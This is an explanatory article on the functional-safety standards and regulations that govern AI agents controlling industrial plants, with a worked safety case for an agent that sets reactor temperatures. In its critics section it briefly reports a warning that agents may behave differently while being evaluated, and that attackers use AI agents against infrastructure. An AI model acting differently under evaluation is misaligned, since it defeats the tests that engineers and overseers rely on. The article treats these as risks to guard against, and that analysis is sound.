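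ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes a later NSA information sheet, aimed mainly at owners of national security and defence systems. The US defence department has gone further with its own equipment. Its guidance sets out how its components "must implement" zero trust, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Releases Zero Trust Guidance for Securing OT Systems*. In May 2026, NSA also published a sheet on the security of the Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect agents to tools.

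CISA's CI Fortify programme advises critical infrastructure operators to prepare to run safely for weeks or months while cut off from suppliers and outside networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. A plant that follows this advice must be able to operate without a cloud-based agent for that long, so it needs people who still know how to run it.

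### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 ask for

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and it defines the SIL failure-rate bands. It requires software developers to specify what the program must do, then trace each requirement to the design, code and tests. Higher SILs require more rigorous methods. An independent assessor reviews the evidence.

A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry covers software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, so it isn't a general ban on AI. A developer may also use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it to the assessor. Still, the entry shows that the committee was wary of programs that choose their own response to a fault.

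A language model fits the standard poorly because nobody can trace a requirement such as "never raise the target while the cooling pump is off" to particular numbers among the model's billions of parameters. Testing the model on one prompt reveals little about how it will respond to a slightly different one. Variation between runs is probably the easier problem. If the plant runs a fixed version on its own computer with most of the randomness removed, the model will usually give the same answer to the same input, including any wrong answers to inputs that nobody tested.

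IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. The owner assesses the hazards, assigns a SIL to each protective function, writes a specification, tests the finished system and controls every later change. The safety instrumented system must be separate enough from the ordinary control system that one failure doesn't disable both.

IEC 61511 also limits how much an owner can rely on an ordinary control system when estimating risk. If the system doesn't meet the standard, the owner may not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in 11 years. If the owner counts it as a layer of protection, it can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of at most 10. These limits apply even to an agent with a perfect ten-year record, so the owner can't use that record to justify a weaker safety trip.

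Some of this is already law in the US. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) 1992 process safety management rule covers plants that hold more than set amounts of listed hazardous chemicals. These plants must have a written procedure for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures. The owner must consider how a change would affect safety before making it, and train the affected staff before start-up. The rule doesn't mention AI, but an agent that takes over decisions from operators would almost certainly count as a change.

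### A bridge between AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, was the first international document on using AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing it into ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements but ranks below a full international standard.

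TR 5469 asks how an AI system could affect a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system | A camera system that stops a robot when a person approaches |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model that writes code for a trip |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent whose set points make a trip act more often |
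| D | Can't affect the safety function | A model that reads exported data and has no way to send commands |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to supply the missing evidence. Nobody has identified such methods for Class III. A small, fixed neural network with well-defined inputs might fall in Class II. A general language model that chooses safety actions probably belongs in Class III for now, since nobody can reliably bound its errors.

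An agent that changes reactor set points is at level C, even if it has no connection to the trip. The classification is helpful because it directs attention to how often the agent causes a trip, which an owner can measure, rather than to how the model works internally.

### How the rules differ by sector

The table compares one important instrument from each sector. EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency, and NERC sets reliability standards for the North American power grid.

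| Instrument | Legal force | Date | Learning systems | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road: EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | Binding for EU type approval | 2022 | Authorities assess the whole driving system, whatever its technology | Safety management audit, tests, reports from vehicles in service |
| Aviation: EASA concept paper on machine learning, issue 2 | Guidance | 2024 | Covers models that stay fixed after training | Operating domain, data quality, model tests, explanations for users |
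| Rail: EU Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment | Binding for significant changes | Applies since 2015 | No specific rule | Accepted codes, a similar existing system or a risk estimate, plus independent assessment |
| Machinery: EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Binding for machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of "self-evolving" safety components | Technical file and risk assessment, including foreseeable changes in behaviour |
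| Power grid: NERC reliability standards | Binding in the US, with fines | Mandatory since 2007 | No specific rule | Records of access and configuration changes, certified operators |

A rule that doesn't mention AI can still be hard for an agent to satisfy. A railway can justify a new signalling component by following an accepted code or comparing it with a similar system already in use. Neither is likely to exist for a language model, so the railway would have to estimate the risk directly, which requires error rates that researchers don't yet know how to bound.

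On the power grid, the main obstacle for agents is NERC's requirement that certified human operators staff the control rooms that run the grid in real time. An agent can advise them, but installing one doesn't remove the requirement.

### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products, such as lifts, that already need outside assessment under other EU laws listed in the Act.

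The list of critical infrastructure covers the control of a town's water supply but not of a private chemical reactor. The reactor's agent could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, keep logs, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. They must also make sure that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. However, a stop button doesn't fulfil the purpose of the oversight rule if the process moves too fast for a person to take over.

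Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure generally assess their own compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption could work for a small controller that is retrained each month within fixed limits, but it is harder to see how a provider could describe next year's language model in advance.

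The Machinery Regulation, which covers physical products, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether this wording covers a model that was trained before sale and has not changed since could be disputed. A machine's control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement, even if its behaviour evolves.

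A factory that adds an agent to a machine it already owns can legally become the manufacturer of the modified machine under this regulation, and must then carry out the conformity assessment itself. This happens if the change, which can be to software alone, wasn't foreseen by the original manufacturer, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for significant new protective measures.

### A safety case for a reactor agent

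Suppose a chemical plant wants an AI agent to adjust a reactor's temperature target, which operators normally keep at 80°C. Above 110°C, the reaction could run away. A short safety case might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the agent in use, a runaway reaction happens at most once in 10,000 years |
| Operating domain | One product and recipe; targets from 75 to 85°C; changes of at most 1 K in ten minutes; all sensors and both cooling pumps working; no start-ups, shutdowns or maintenance |
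| Hazards | A target that is too high for the available cooling, a late correction, a false temperature reading, a manipulated instruction |
| Evidence | Tests of the limits with deliberately bad commands, equipment failure records, a validated simulator, results from staged deployment |
| Independent protection | A separate sensor and trip that stop the feed and start emergency cooling at 95°C, with a failure probability of at most 0.001 |
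| Change control | A new model, prompt, tool, limit or recipe reopens the case |
| Withdrawal | Conventional control at 80°C takes over outside the operating domain or after any trip |

The engineers could find the hazards with System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which ASD's ACSC recommends for agents. They would look for ways a command could be dangerous even if no component breaks. The agent might fail to lower the target when cooling weakens, or raise it when one pump is under repair. It might give the right command too late, or keep a high target for too long. The engineers would then trace each case to a cause, such as an outdated maintenance log, and add a limit or check.

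The required strength of the trip follows from the claim. The owner assumes that the reactor reaches 95°C once in ten years, which is slightly more often than the minimum IEC 61511 allows for ordinary control. The trip's probability of failure on demand can then be at most

0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001,

the strictest value in the SIL 2 band. The trip must also act early enough to keep the temperature below 110°C, which the engineers have to show separately.

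The assumption of one demand in ten years needs the closest scrutiny, because the agent can increase the number of demands without leaving its permitted range. If cooling fails and the reactor warms by 2 K a minute, it reaches the trip temperature in 7.5 minutes from 80°C but in only 5 minutes from 85°C. An operator who needs 6 minutes to start the spare pump would therefore prevent the trip only if the reactor started at 80°C. The owner has to estimate how often demands would occur at 85°C.

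By the rule of three, confirming that estimate from operating experience would take 30 years without a trip. The owner therefore needs to show that no permitted sequence of targets can bring the reactor to 95°C while the equipment works, and then use failure records to estimate how often the equipment fails. Counting how often the temperature passes 90°C would give an earlier warning if the estimate is wrong.

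A single trip wouldn't refute the assumption of one demand in ten years, because at that rate about 10% of years would include at least one trip. But only about 0.5% of years would include two or more. The owner could suspend the agent after any trip until engineers find the cause, and withdraw the safety case after a second trip within 12 months.

Change control has to cover the prompt and tools as well as the model, because a new line in the prompt can alter the agent's choices and a new tool can give it access to other equipment. If a cloud provider can replace the model without notice, the plant can't follow its own change procedure, so the contract should fix the version. After a change, the engineers can keep the parts of the safety case that don't depend on the model, such as the limits and the trip, but they have to repeat the tests of the agent.

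This safety case depends on limits outside the language model and on a safety trip the model can't access, so its main argument would hold even if the model made a bad decision. The case covers only a runaway reaction, and a release of toxic gas through a vent would need its own analysis.

### Do the rules block useful systems?

Critics can argue that safety standards require evidence no neural network can provide, however well it performs. They can cite Waymo's injury record or the steam savings that ENEOS reports as examples of good performance. If a rule delays a safer system, people suffer injuries that the system would have prevented, and accident reports won't list the delay as a cause.

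The objection is most convincing where AI can do something that conventional protection can't. For example, a camera with a neural network might recognise a person crouching behind a pallet, while a light barrier only detects that something has crossed a line. But developers of such systems can't easily plan for approval when it is unclear what evidence would be enough. CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety requirements of industrial plants.

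Regulators also have good reasons for caution, because a faulty agent controlling a plant can injure people who never agreed to the risk. Tests are less informative than they look, too. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations.

Attackers are already targeting the equipment that agents would control. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Iran-affiliated attackers disrupted industrial controllers at US infrastructure sites, causing operational and financial losses. In November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were also using AI agents and said it had responded to numerous such incidents, including some at critical infrastructure organisations (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal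 Agencies*). These agents use familiar methods but work faster and against more targets, which makes any new connection into a plant riskier.

The rules block less than critics suggest. ENEOS, Aramco and Google all let AI control real equipment while conventional safety systems stayed in place, and the reactor case follows the same pattern. The difficulty is greatest when the learned system must provide the protection, as with the camera. Regulators should say what evidence they would accept in such cases, and TS 22440 and the outside assessments under the Machinery Regulation are steps in that direction. Keeping language models out of a boiler's low-water trip sacrifices almost nothing, because a float switch already provides that protection.
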